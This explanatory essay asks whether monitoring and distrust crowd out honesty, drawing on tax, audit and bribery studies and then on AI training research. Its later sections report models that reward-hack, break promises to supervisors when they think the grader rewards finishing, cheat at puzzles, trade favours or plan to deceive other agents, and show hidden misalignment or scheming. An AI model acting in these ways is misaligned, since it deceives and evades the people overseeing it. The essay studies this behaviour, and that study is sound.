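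The most useful evidence would come from moving some staff, chosen at random, to offices with a different audit history. If audits had built a habit of honesty, these staff would stay honest even among less honest colleagues. If audits had only changed what staff expected of their colleagues, those who moved would soon behave like everyone else in the new office. If audits had crowded out civic virtue, staff who had been audited would claim more than staff who never had, wherever they went. The researchers would also have to track everyone who resigned, because strict audits could change an office's honesty just by changing who was willing to work there.

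## Do the findings apply to constitutions and officeholders?

A town clerk with an expense account is closer to the people Hume worried about than a student or a day care parent is, but even she can't raise taxes or rewrite the audit rules. Most people in the experiments so far had even less power, and far less money was at stake. The villagers in Senegal were deciding what to do with about $2. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) studies Brazilian municipalities that receive an average of 15 million reais a year from the federal government, and estimates that local officials diverted about 30 percent of the money auditors examined. With that much money involved, a rule that stops even a modest share of the theft can be worth losing a good deal of good will, although a mayor who stops being honest also does far more harm than a parent who starts coming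 late.

Officeholders also choose their position, whereas a student assigned the role of employee in an experiment plays it under whatever rules the experiment has. People who find the rules of public office insulting can stay out of politics, so a strict rule can change who governs even if it changes nobody's character.

Constitutional limits also apply to everyone who holds an office, and Schnedler and Vadovic found that people react less badly to control that isn't aimed at them alone. Officials may still resent the loss of freedom, as many Germans did when they considered climate rules that applied to everyone.

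### Swiss taxpayers

Frey's main statistical evidence about constitutions concerns taxpayers. Each Swiss canton sets its own income tax, and some cantons give voters much more say than others. Frey and colleagues use citizens' meetings, referendums and initiatives to classify about a third of the cantons as pure direct democracies and another third as purely representative. They then use figures from 1965, 1970 and 1978 to estimate how the type of democracy affects the share of income that people fail to declare, holding constant tax rates, deductions, income and the proportion of older taxpayers.

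| | Effect on undeclared share of income | t-value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct democracy | −7.70 points | −3.80 |
| Representative democracy | +4.02 points | 2.23 |
| One more audit per 1,000 taxpayers | −3.52 points | −1.98 |
| Penalty rate | −2.42 | −0.62 |

A t-value is an estimate divided by its standard error. Researchers usually call a result significant if its t-value is above about 2 or below about -2. The figure for representative democracy comes from a separate regression.

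Frey and colleagues conclude that one can't presume deterrence works, because neither audits nor penalties had a significant effect. But audits were associated with less evasion, and their t-statistic of 1.98 was just short of the cutoff of about 2.02 for a regression of this size. Cantons may also audit more where they suspect more cheating, which would make audits look less effective than they are.

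The sample is smaller than the 78 observations Frey and colleagues report. That figure would mean 26 cantons in three years, but the twenty-sixth canton, Jura, was too new to be included, and the regression's statistics imply about 50 observations, or two for each of the other 25. A canton's institutions and habits hardly change in a few years, so its second observation may add little to its first. If it added nothing, the t-value for direct democracy would fall from 3.8 to about 2.7, which is still statistically significant, and the one for representative democracy would fall from 2.2 to about 1.6, which is not.

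Cantons didn't adopt direct democracy at random, either. People who have long trusted one another may be more likely both to keep their canton's citizens' meetings and to pay their taxes. The regressions don't control for language or population, though French-speaking and German-speaking cantons differ in many ways besides their constitutions. Researchers also can't observe hidden income directly, so they infer it from the gap between estimated and declared income. An error in estimating a canton's income will therefore look like a difference in honesty.

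If direct democracy does make taxpayers more honest, the reason may be that referendums check politicians, not that they show trust in citizens. People may pay more willingly where they can stop the government from wasting their money. In that case, a constraint on officeholders has strengthened civic virtue among citizens, which a defender of the knave principle could accept. The tax figures also provide no evidence about whether legislators in those cantons became more public-spirited, although Frey wants constitutions to show trust in legislators too.

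For *Trust Breeds Trust*, Feld and Frey (2002) sent a questionnaire to the tax offices of all 26 cantons to look for signs of trust. Offices in the more directly democratic cantons were less inclined to assume that mistakes on tax returns favoured the taxpayer, and somewhat less likely to summon people who had declared too little. But these cantons had as many tax inspectors per taxpayer as the others, and they imposed heavier fines on people who filed no return. The fine rose by about 1,900 francs for each point on a six-point scale of direct democracy. Their maximum fines for evasion tended to be lower.

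This looks more like Pettit's approach than like a government that has stopped guarding against knaves. The tax office is polite to people who mostly comply and severe with those who refuse to take part. But the evidence is limited, because officials were describing how they themselves treat taxpayers, and they did so more than twenty years after the tax figures end.

Pommerehne and Frey address crowding out more directly in *The effects of tax administration on tax morale*, arguing that more auditing damages tax morale (the willingness to pay without being forced to) more in cantons with referendums than in those without. If so, cantons with referendums have more reason to limit audits, yet Feld and Frey found that they police taxpayers about as much as the others do.

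Frey and colleagues also compare countries. They associate Switzerland and the United States with trusting tax systems and high tax morale, and West Germany, France and Italy with distrusting systems and low morale. But American employers withhold income tax from workers' pay, a practice Frey and colleagues themselves use as an example of distrust.

Other countries may not be able to copy the Swiss result. In a later comparison, *Referendums, Trust, and Tax Evasion*, Hug and Spörri (2011) found that referendums strengthen the link between trust and tax morale, though this depends on the type of referendum. In a later summary, they infer that introducing referendums could raise tax morale in countries where trust is high and lower it where trust is low.

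### Auditing village heads and mayors

Studying how officials respond to distrust requires measuring what they steal. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) did this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800. Afterwards, engineers dug samples from the road to estimate how much material it contained, checked local prices and asked villagers what the workers had earned. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent.

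A project normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Olken chose some districts at random and, after their villages had received funding but before they began building, told them that an audit was certain. The auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting. In unwarned villages, 27.7 percent of the road money was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in warned ones. If audits had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seventeen. When Olken includes drains and retaining walls, the gap is slightly larger and less likely to be due to chance. But one alternative analysis of the road alone reduces it from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8, which could easily be due to chance.

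An official who resents being distrusted might also stop taking care over things that no auditor counts. Olken's data allow a rough check. The engineers recorded how compact each road was and whether its rocks were the right size and shape, which costs little to get right. Olken used these measurements to test whether audits had led villages to choose more competent builders. The audits did not change the measurements, so the builders don't seem to have become more careless either.

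The audits also led project officials to give more jobs to their relatives. The officials may have replaced a form of corruption that auditors would notice with one that was harder to condemn. The auditors had trouble proving theft. They reported at least one problem in 90 percent of the villages, but these problems were mostly missing paperwork, which was rarely enough for a prosecution. The threat was greater for village heads who faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimates that audits would bring the missing share down to about 6 percent in their villages.

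Olken also tried to involve more villagers in the meetings where officials account for the money. In some villages he had hundreds of invitations distributed, and in others he added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but the share of money missing hardly fell. Invitations did reduce the amount missing from wages, probably because workers had a strong interest in checking their own pay. They had no effect on the amount missing from materials, which made up about three quarters of spending. This is some evidence against Frey's view that participation works better than control from above. But checking accounts at a meeting is itself a form of monitoring, and it gives villagers much less power than a referendum does.

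Brazil's audits provide evidence about what happens after the auditors leave. Since 2003, the federal government has picked municipalities in a public lottery and sent a team of 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two. Avis and colleagues found that municipalities that had been audited before had 7.9 percent fewer acts of corruption than those being audited for the first time. If audits made mayors less honest by insulting them, the previously audited municipalities should have had more corruption.

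Avis and colleagues estimate that the audits saved each municipality 355,000 reais a year, assuming the corrupt acts they prevented were of average size. A mayor who takes fewer but larger bribes would lower the count of corrupt acts without costing the public any less.

The audits seem to have worked through fear more than habit. A past audit made a later police crackdown or conviction 20 percent more likely, and Avis and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the fall in corruption to the legal consequences that mayors expected. Corruption also fell when auditors had visited a neighbouring municipality, but only where local radio or television could report the news. Hearing about an audit on the radio gives a mayor no practice in acting honestly, so Kogelmann's theory of habit can't explain this fall. Because another audit was always possible, the study doesn't show how mayors would behave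 if they no longer expected any.

Avis and colleagues describe other studies that also found that audits reduce corruption. In 2009, the Brazilian government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them in a year's time. Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig found that the announcement reduced the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20 percent. In Puerto Rico, audit reports published shortly before an election reduced corruption at first, but the effect had faded by later rounds of audits.

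A mayor whose town is chosen for audit by lottery has no reason to think that anyone suspects him in particular, so the audit is a check on his office more than on him. Audits that followed complaints might cause more resentment. The lottery audits don't seem to have discouraged good candidates. Avis and colleagues found no change in who ran when the incumbent couldn't stand again, but they compared only recorded characteristics of the candidates, which don't include honesty.

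### Bribes at the film club

The most striking evidence that monitoring can destroy honesty comes from a laboratory-style experiment with a German student film club. In *Deterrence versus intrinsic motivation*, Schulze and Frank (2003) told students waiting for a film to start that the club had dropped a 200-mark note down a drainpipe and needed a plumber to retrieve it. Each student chose one of ten plumbers on the club's behalf. The cheapest charged 20 marks and offered no bribe, and each further option cost the club 20 marks more and paid the student 16 marks more, up to a bribe of 144 marks. Schulze and Frank then drew one student's form and actually made the payments it called for.

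At a showing of a different film, the researchers added a risk of detection that rose with the size of the bribe, up to two in three. A student who was caught got nothing, and the club hired the cheapest plumber.

| | No monitoring | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Students who took no bribe | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| Students who chose the largest bribe | 28.8% | 12.6% |
| Average bribe chosen | 87.9 marks | 91.4 marks |

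Monitoring deterred the greediest students, but only two of the 230 who faced it chose the honest plumber. Schulze and Frank conclude that monitoring increased corruption, as measured by the average bribe.

That measure counts the bribes students chose, including those they would have lost when caught. The club would care more about what it paid. A plumber's price was 20 marks plus 1.25 times the bribe, so without monitoring the club would pay an average of

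20 + 1.25 × 87.9 ≈ 130 marks

With monitoring, no choice gave a student an expected bribe of more than 56 marks once the risk of detection is included. The club's average cost was therefore at most

20 + 1.25 × 56 = 90 marks

Monitoring saved the club at least 40 marks, not counting the cost of monitoring, even though it left almost nobody honest. This illustrates Brennan and Buchanan's argument on a small scale, and the result depends on the number of honest students. The club gained overall because it had so few of them to lose. If more than about two fifths of the students had been honest without monitoring, losing them all could have cost the club more than it gained from restraining the rest.

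The loss of honesty in the experiment has another possible explanation. Students who faced monitoring saw a list of bribes, probabilities and dice rolls, which may have made the decision look like a gambling puzzle. Most of them solved it well, since 64 percent picked one of the two options with the highest expected bribe. A real official who might be audited has no such list, and risks disgrace or prison as well as losing the bribe. The two conditions also involved different audiences on different occasions, so random assignment can't rule out other differences between them.

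### Honest waste

Theft is only part of what goes wrong in government. Avis and colleagues found that past audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, as opposed to corruption. They also cite a 2009 study by Oriana Bandiera and colleagues, who estimated that more than 80 percent of the waste in Italian public purchasing was passive, meaning the official responsible gained nothing from it. The threat of prosecution for theft won't improve an official who overpays for paper because he is badly organized or because the approved procedure forces him to, and more paperwork could make him worse.

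Bandiera and other colleagues ran an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, that gave randomly chosen purchasing officers more freedom and limited the documents auditors could demand from them. The officers paid lower prices for comparable goods, especially where auditors had been slow to approve purchases. In Nigeria's civil service, Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger found that organizations completed more of their projects when they gave staff more autonomy, and fewer when they relied more on incentives and monitoring. Dan Honig found that aid agencies that tightly controlled their field staff did worse in unpredictable places, and that tight control was a greater handicap where results were hard to measure.

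These findings support giving officials room to use their judgment, but they don't show that trust made anyone more virtuous. A purchasing officer in Punjab who no longer has to wait months for an auditor's signature can get a better price without caring any more about the public. The Nigerian and aid agency results are correlations, and managers may give more freedom to staff who were already doing well.

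NYU's *If you want to contain corruption promote intrinsic motivation* (2023) makes a stronger argument against control. It warns that a focus on deterrence may lead officials to believe that corruption is widespread and that nobody trusts them, which could weaken their motivation. Audits could have this effect, but in the Brazilian study, news of a neighbour's audit made mayors less corrupt.

### Who applies when the pay goes up

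In Schulze and Frank's experiment, half the students were promised a fixed payment of 40 marks if their form was drawn. The payment made no difference to the bribes they chose when nobody was monitoring them. Those who could lose it by being caught chose somewhat smaller bribes, though the evidence for this is weak. Good pay seems to have restrained them by giving them something to lose, and there was no sign that it made them more loyal.

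Pay can also affect who wants the job. In the earlier example illustrating Brennan's selection argument, a higher salary made public office attractive to knaves. *Dynamic reform of public institutions* (Valasek 2016) describes two experiments that randomly varied the pay on offer, with opposite results. Higher wages for community development agents in Mexico attracted applicants with more public-service motivation. In Uganda, higher expected earnings for community health promoters attracted applicants who cared less about helping others.

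Valasek suggests that the employers' reputations explain the difference. The Mexican government ran the first programme, and Mexico ranked 103rd out of 175 countries on an index of perceived corruption. BRAC, one of the world's most highly regarded charities, ran the second. In Valasek's model, public-spirited people prefer to work with others like themselves, while a pay rise attracts public-spirited people and everyone else in equal numbers.

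Suppose a corrupt agency has 100 staff, 20 of them public-spirited, and a pay rise brings in 10 more public-spirited people and 10 others. The public-spirited share rises from 20 percent to 25 percent (30 out of 120). The same hiring at an agency with 80 public-spirited staff out of 100 lowers the share from 80 percent to 75 percent. A government reforming a corrupt agency might therefore need to raise pay first, to attract enough public-spirited people to improve its reputation, and hold pay down later to discourage the others. It would fail if it copied the modest salaries of a well-run agency from the start.

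The theory fits both experiments, but two cases can't establish it. Working for a government and promoting health for a charity differ in many ways besides the employer's reputation, and neither job involves winning an election.

Valasek also cites evidence that the people who seek government jobs differ greatly between countries. Public employees in Western Europe tend to be more altruistic than private-sector employees. Two studies in India found that people hoping to work for the government were more likely than their peers to behave corruptly. Brennan and Buchanan's guess that government attracts more than its share of knaves may be right in some countries and wrong in others. Where it is right, strict rules would restrain more dishonest people and could corrupt fewer honest ones.

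### Different rules for different tasks

The evidence favours constraint when the aim is to prevent theft by officials. Audits reduced theft in Indonesia and Brazil. Monitoring seems to have destroyed almost all the honesty at the film club, but the club would still have been better off with it. The case for trust is stronger where officials need judgment and nobody can easily check the result. An engineer can measure how much gravel went into a road, but not whether the village should have built a school instead. It would make sense to audit a mayor's accounts strictly and leave her considerable freedom over what to build.

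That advice still leaves much of the argument about constitutions untested. An audit may discourage a mayor from stealing, but it doesn't stop her from passing a bad law. A second chamber can block a law whether or not its sponsor is honest, but none of these studies shows how such a veto affects a legislator's character.

No one can randomly assign constitutions to countries, but a willing state could randomly assign charters to several hundred small towns. Some charters would let the council spend money on its own authority, others would require a second elected board to approve the spending, and the rest would let residents force a referendum on any spending decision. Within each group, half the towns would face audits chosen by lottery, and the other half would be audited only after a complaint. The experiment would last for two elections, and then every town would return to the same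 rules.

Researchers could measure missing money as Olken did. They could also send councillors letters in which people who live elsewhere, and so can't vote for them, ask for help. Answering these letters would bring no political reward. If the second board crowded out civic virtue, its councillors would answer fewer of them than councillors who could spend freely. If Kogelmann is right, they would answer more, and would keep doing so after the board was gone. The researchers would need to follow councillors who served throughout, and compare the people who stood for election under each charter, to separate changes in character from changes in who holds office. Comparing the two kinds of audit would show whether officials mind being checked at all or only when it implies suspicion.

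## Could training an AI as if it were untrustworthy make it so?

AI developers can come close to an experiment that is impossible with people, which is to raise the same person twice, once among people who trust her and once among people who don't. They can train two copies of a language model, a program that writes text by predicting the next word, on material that differs only in what it says or implies about AI, and then compare how the copies behave. The question also matters in practice, because developers have to decide how much suspicion to build into the training of systems whose dispositions they can't yet verify.

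Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. From this it learns facts, grammar, and how different kinds of people (and fictional robots) tend to talk and act. Developers then train it further to behave consistently as a helpful assistant. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Any honesty the model has is a tendency it acquired in training, not a rule someone wrote into it that it can't break.

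Distrust could affect a model in three ways. The training text may describe AI systems as treacherous, the training set-up may imply that this particular model has bad intentions, and users may treat the finished model as a suspect. A user's threat can change how the model behaves in that conversation, but it normally has no effect on the next one and doesn't change the model's disposition unless developers later train on the conversation.

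### What the training text says about AI

People have written about murderous machines for a century, and more recently about AI systems that deceive their developers. A model learns from this writing before anyone trains it to act as an AI assistant. Alex Turner, who writes about AI safety, uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the danger that such writing could lead a model to act against the intentions of its developers or users.

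Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*, and credit essays by Turner, Joe Carlsmith and the pseudonymous writers Janus and nostalgebraist with inspiring it. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents about AI, about 9 percent of the total, and repeated other text to fill the gap. The remaining two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 percent of specially written documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. One model's documents showed the systems doing what their developers would want, while the other's showed them doing the opposite.

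The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the other 1,503, which the researchers used to test whether any effect carried over.

| Training text | Misaligned answers, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned answers, situations held back |
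|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while the effect of bad examples was small and did not carry over. Even after training on thousands of documents about treacherous AI for each question, the model gave the misaligned answer no more often than random guessing would, which is half the time. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary discussion of AI does harm, since removing that discussion from the training data cut misaligned answers by about a third on covered questions and nearly half on the others.

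Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants. When they also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one pretrained on text about aligned AI gave misaligned answers 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one pretrained on ordinary text. The model pretrained on text about misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already learned to represent it. In some other versions, which added the documents about misaligned AI only late in pretraining, the harm lasted.

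The models were too weak to do complicated tasks, so the questions measured what each model predicted an AI assistant would choose, not what the model would do with real power. The researchers could afford only one training run for each main version, and they didn't use reinforcement learning in their further training, though leading developers rely on it heavily. The aligned documents often described an AI considering the misaligned option and explained why it refused. These explanations may have helped the model as much as the good reputation the documents gave AI.

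Girardi and colleagues found no sign that economics courses made students more selfish. But a model can less easily than a student treat what it learns as being about somebody else, because it is trained on text about AI assistants and then given the instruction "You are an AI assistant".

Training text can also make a model distrust people. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fine-tuned copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about how people use chatbots. The documents for every copy covered the same 1,625 situations. In one copy's documents, people mostly used chatbots to help others, and in another's, they mostly used them to exploit others. After training, the second copy inferred bad intentions in 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with no more than 2 percent for any other copy.

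Kumar and colleagues also had the copies play a game in which a player starts with $10 and can send some of it to a partner. The money triples on the way, and the partner may return part of it. Some partners had a record of ten earlier exchanges in which they had returned very little. The copy that had read about exploitative users sent such a person an average of 8 cents, but sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. The copy that had read about helpful users sent about $4.30 to the person and $5.40 to the device. The distrustful copy was therefore avoiding people with a bad record rather than risk in general, and when the partner had no record, it sent more than the original model did.

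The most worrying result comes from a simulation in which five agents shared a resource that they could exhaust by taking too much. When one distrustful copy joined four ordinary agents, all 15 groups exhausted the resource within 12 months. In every group, the distrustful copy privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. When the fifth agent was instead a copy that had read about helpful users, 14 of 15 groups avoided exhausting the resource.

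Training the copy on documents about other people's knavery made it act like a knave, which seems to fit what critics of the knave principle would predict. Training on text about misaligned AI didn't reproduce the effect. But the copy planned to deceive the group, which looks more like imitation of the people in the documents than conditional cooperation. Conditional cooperators who expect others to take too much would merely stop holding back. Kumar and colleagues found that the copy's beliefs about users shifted even when they removed descriptions of how assistants behave, but the documents still described human exploitation in detail, which the copy could have imitated.

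### What the training set-up implies

A model can also learn about itself from the tasks it is trained to do. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Something similar can follow from reward hacking, earning a high score by a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the test without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to do this also misbehaved in other ways.

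A remedy called inoculation prompting shows that the stated meaning of an act matters as well as the act itself. Researchers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model. Two papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, describe the method. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on programs written to cheat on their tests. If the training prompts asked for code that worked only on the given test, the model cheated less afterwards and solved more problems properly. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used a blunter instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code, reward hacking, and even harmless but eccentric opinions about art and music.

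This instruction helped, which suggests that harsh words alone aren't enough to spoil a model. Tan and colleagues suggest that it works by making the bad examples less surprising. Insecure code is odd coming from a helpful assistant, so training on it shifts the model's general character. The instruction makes such code expected by describing the assistant as evil, so the model can learn to produce it with little of that shift. An instruction that mentioned code but not errors in it didn't help.

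Frey's snow-clearing resident loses a good motive because inspections give her an outside reason to shovel. Inoculation gives a model an outside reason for bad conduct, which keeps that conduct from becoming part of its character. The same process could keep good conduct from becoming part of its character too. Tan and colleagues trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with the instruction "You always capitalize your responses". Once they removed the instruction, the model almost never used capitals but still answered in Spanish. If honesty works the same way, a model that practises honesty only when it is told that inspectors are watching may not be honest when it isn't told so.

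That is a large extrapolation from typography, and one of Wichers and colleagues' results is evidence against it. They added instructions to misbehave to training examples that showed only good behaviour, and found no significant loss of performance on the tasks. A false and insulting instruction seems to do little damage when the model is learning conduct that contradicts it. The method is also sensitive to wording. In training meant to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

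Inoculation may also hide bad behaviour without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad examples and tried three remedies: mixing in good examples, adding good examples afterwards, and inoculation. The models passed the usual tests but misbehaved when a question resembled their training. For example, when insecure code made up a fifth of the training mix, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22 percent of its answers were misaligned when it had to fill in a template that looked like code. A model with that pattern of behaviour doesn't have a civic disposition. After inoculation, prompts similar in form to the original instruction could bring the bad behaviour back, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was smaller when the models learned from their own outputs or from examples that included reasoning, as is likely in real training.

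### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning needn't imply anything insulting about a model, but it resembles the treatment of a knave in one respect, because it rewards conduct regardless of motive. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and one whose goal is a high score will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run meant only to make it more capable, with no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each version on false documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise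 a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which later proved necessary to finish its task.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise when it believed honesty would score well and usually broke it otherwise, as a knave would. In tests of coding style, the models increasingly sided with the grader over their users and developers, but hardly changed which side they took when other authorities disagreed, so the pattern isn't a general deference to authority. Another model, trained specifically to reward-hack, followed the grader's supposed coding preferences far more than the unmodified model did, with a gap of 86 points instead of 33.

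This is the closest example in the AI evidence of a sanction producing a knave, but it isn't clearly a case of crowding out. The early version of the model broke its promise more often than either figure in the table before it read any of the false documents, so it had no settled honesty for the rewards to crowd out. Training seems to have made the model more responsive to rewards without making it less honest overall. A defender of the knave principle could also point to the 9 percent, which shows that a grader can get honesty by rewarding it.

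Such a model might not stay honest when nobody is grading it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, warns that the model might behave honestly only because it infers that someone is scoring its honesty. Punishing it for lying might then teach it only which lies lose points. The paper cites signs of the same habit in newer models. Anthropic found awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of the Claude Opus 4.8 training episodes it sampled.

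Anthropic has tried to train its Claude models on reasons as well as rewards. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) sets a few absolute limits but consists mostly of explanation, because the company wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree with the reasoning". According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, the limits include a ban on helping to make biological weapons, and Anthropic uses the document in training, for example to rank the model's responses. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic said when it announced the document that this is because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

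That reason is a kind of distrust, but it resembles the builder's contract more than the sick-day limit. It applies to every current model, doesn't imply that any of them acts in bad faith, and comes with an explanation, as Bowles advises for fines. To find out whether the explanation helps, a developer would have to train two models on the same limits, one with the reasons and one without, and compare them in situations the limits don't cover.

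### Trusting and threatening a finished model

Some programmers now threaten their AI systems. One popular collection of prompts warns coding agents that a better model will replace them if they fail. *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) compared a prompt like this with one that expressed trust in the agent's ability and judgment, and with no special prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 worked through nine real debugging problems five times under each condition. With no special prompt, it found an average of 38.6 issues per run that the task hadn't mentioned, compared with 42.4 with the threatening prompt and 48.2 with the trusting one.

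The trusting prompt also contained a five-step method for finding bugs, so the improvement may have nothing to do with trust. The study's only author wrote the prompt and is promoting it. The counts in an earlier round are also inconsistent, since the trusted agent supposedly found 51 hidden problems but only 33 in total. The result for threats is more useful, because crowding out should have made the agent less thorough than it was with no prompt. Threats did no damage, though they produced no significant improvement either.

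In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested how often five models cheated at puzzles such as Wordle. They gave the models a file system in which they had hidden the solution and an exploitable bug. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning barely changed how often it cheated, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less when told this. An explicit ban reduced cheating in all five models, though not to zero. So the ban doesn't seem to have suggested cheating to models that wouldn't otherwise have tried it, which was Pettit's worry about penalties in the library. Models cheated more on harder puzzles, and in a version where they remembered earlier games, a model that had cheated once almost always did so again.

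Doubting a model's ability may do more harm than doubting its honesty. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) added short messages to a range of tasks for five older models. Promising a $1,000 reward or threatening punishment made a model more likely to choose one task over another, but didn't reliably improve its work. Models did worse when told that the task was probably too hard for them and that trying would make no difference. An employee might also give up after hearing this, but a model might simply take it as a request for a half-hearted answer.

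Payments can also raise cooperation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten copies of a model each needed information that other copies held. Copies lost nothing by sharing, and the instructions told them all to maximize the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 still achieved only 17 percent of what was possible. When the researchers automated the requests, o3 and two other models still withheld information, so they weren't just failing to ask for it. A small bonus for each piece they shared led such models to cooperate. Bowles's price list for chores had the opposite effect on his children, but they had been helping beforehand and these models hadn't. Paying the models that already shared freely would be a better test of crowding out.

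### Agents with a manager

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 20 tokens each per round, which they could keep or put in a common pot. The pot grew by 60 percent and the agents shared it equally, so an agent got back only 0.32 tokens for each token it contributed. In some versions, one agent served as a manager who could fine or reward the others.

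Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement gets free riders to contribute. Groups of Grok agents contributed something 16 percent of the time on their own and 100 percent of the time under a manager. But only the agents under a manager could talk to one another. In a separate comparison without a manager, communication raised Grok's rate from 4.5 to 95 percent. Qwen, the most persistent free rider, reached 62 percent with full communication and between 56 and 76 percent with both communication and a manager. Most of the apparent effect of enforcement may therefore come from communication, which also helped the Colombian villagers in the forest game more than fines did.

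The experiment also varied the manager's pay and how openly the manager punished. When the manager's job was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen agents privately offered favours in exchange for votes. When it was paid, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents did too, but GPT-4o agents never did. When punishment was anonymous, so that an agent lost tokens without learning who had taken them or why, several models broke more of their promises. Claude's rate rose from zero to 2 percent and Grok's from zero to 4.3 percent. Qwen broke about 21 percent of its promises either way, and DeepSeek broke none.

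Seyedin and colleagues read this as evidence that the models' honesty depends on the rules in force. But the agents' instructions were to maximize their own earnings, so an agent that traded favours for a paid job was doing as it was told, and the experiment can't show that the salary corrupted it. The researchers ran each version five times and don't report how much the results varied, so the small differences in promise-breaking could be chance. They also didn't remove the manager partway through a game, which a test of lasting effects would require.

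### Is there any virtue to crowd out?

Distrust can crowd out a model's moral motive only if the model has one, and some models behave as if they do. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played a similar game and were not told what to aim for. Llama 3.3 agents contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens and GPT-4o agents 13.7, while agents based on o1-mini, an early model designed to reason at length, contributed 5.4. The agents could join a group whose members rewarded and punished each other, so good will may not explain all of the difference. These models are also old, but the tendency to cooperate or free ride clearly varies from one model to another.

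It is much less clear whether such dispositions involve anything like a motive. *Motivation in Large Language Models* reports that a model's stated enthusiasm for a task predicts how well it performs. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that outcomes models consistently ranked above others didn't work as incentives when offered, though other cues did affect the quality of the models' work. People usually work to get what they want. If models don't, their stated preferences are a poor guide to how a reward or an insult will affect them.

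A model could also show the whole pattern of crowding out through imitation, without any resentment. Human writing is full of employees who stop making an effort once the boss starts checking up on them, and a model that has learned to continue such stories may also reduce its effort when it is the one being checked. The practical result might be the same as with resentment, but the developer could respond by training the model on different stories, whereas an employer who has offended her staff has to treat them better.

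Højmark and colleagues' method could separate the two explanations. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on documents saying that AI systems become careless and dishonest under suspicion, and another on documents saying that suspicion makes them more careful. They would then give both copies the same suspicious instructions. If the copies reacted in opposite ways, each as its documents described, imitation would be the better explanation. If both behaved worse, something about suspicion itself would be the cause. Even if the results favored imitation, changed learning, one of the mechanisms that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes propose for people, would still be plausible because it doesn't depend on resentment.

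### Safeguards for a model nobody can read

Developers have good reasons not to rely on trust. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of leading models. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a more ordinary fault already deserves substantial concern. Current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected answers into a program or playing down problems in their work. Redwood fears that such motives could eventually help AI systems take power from people.

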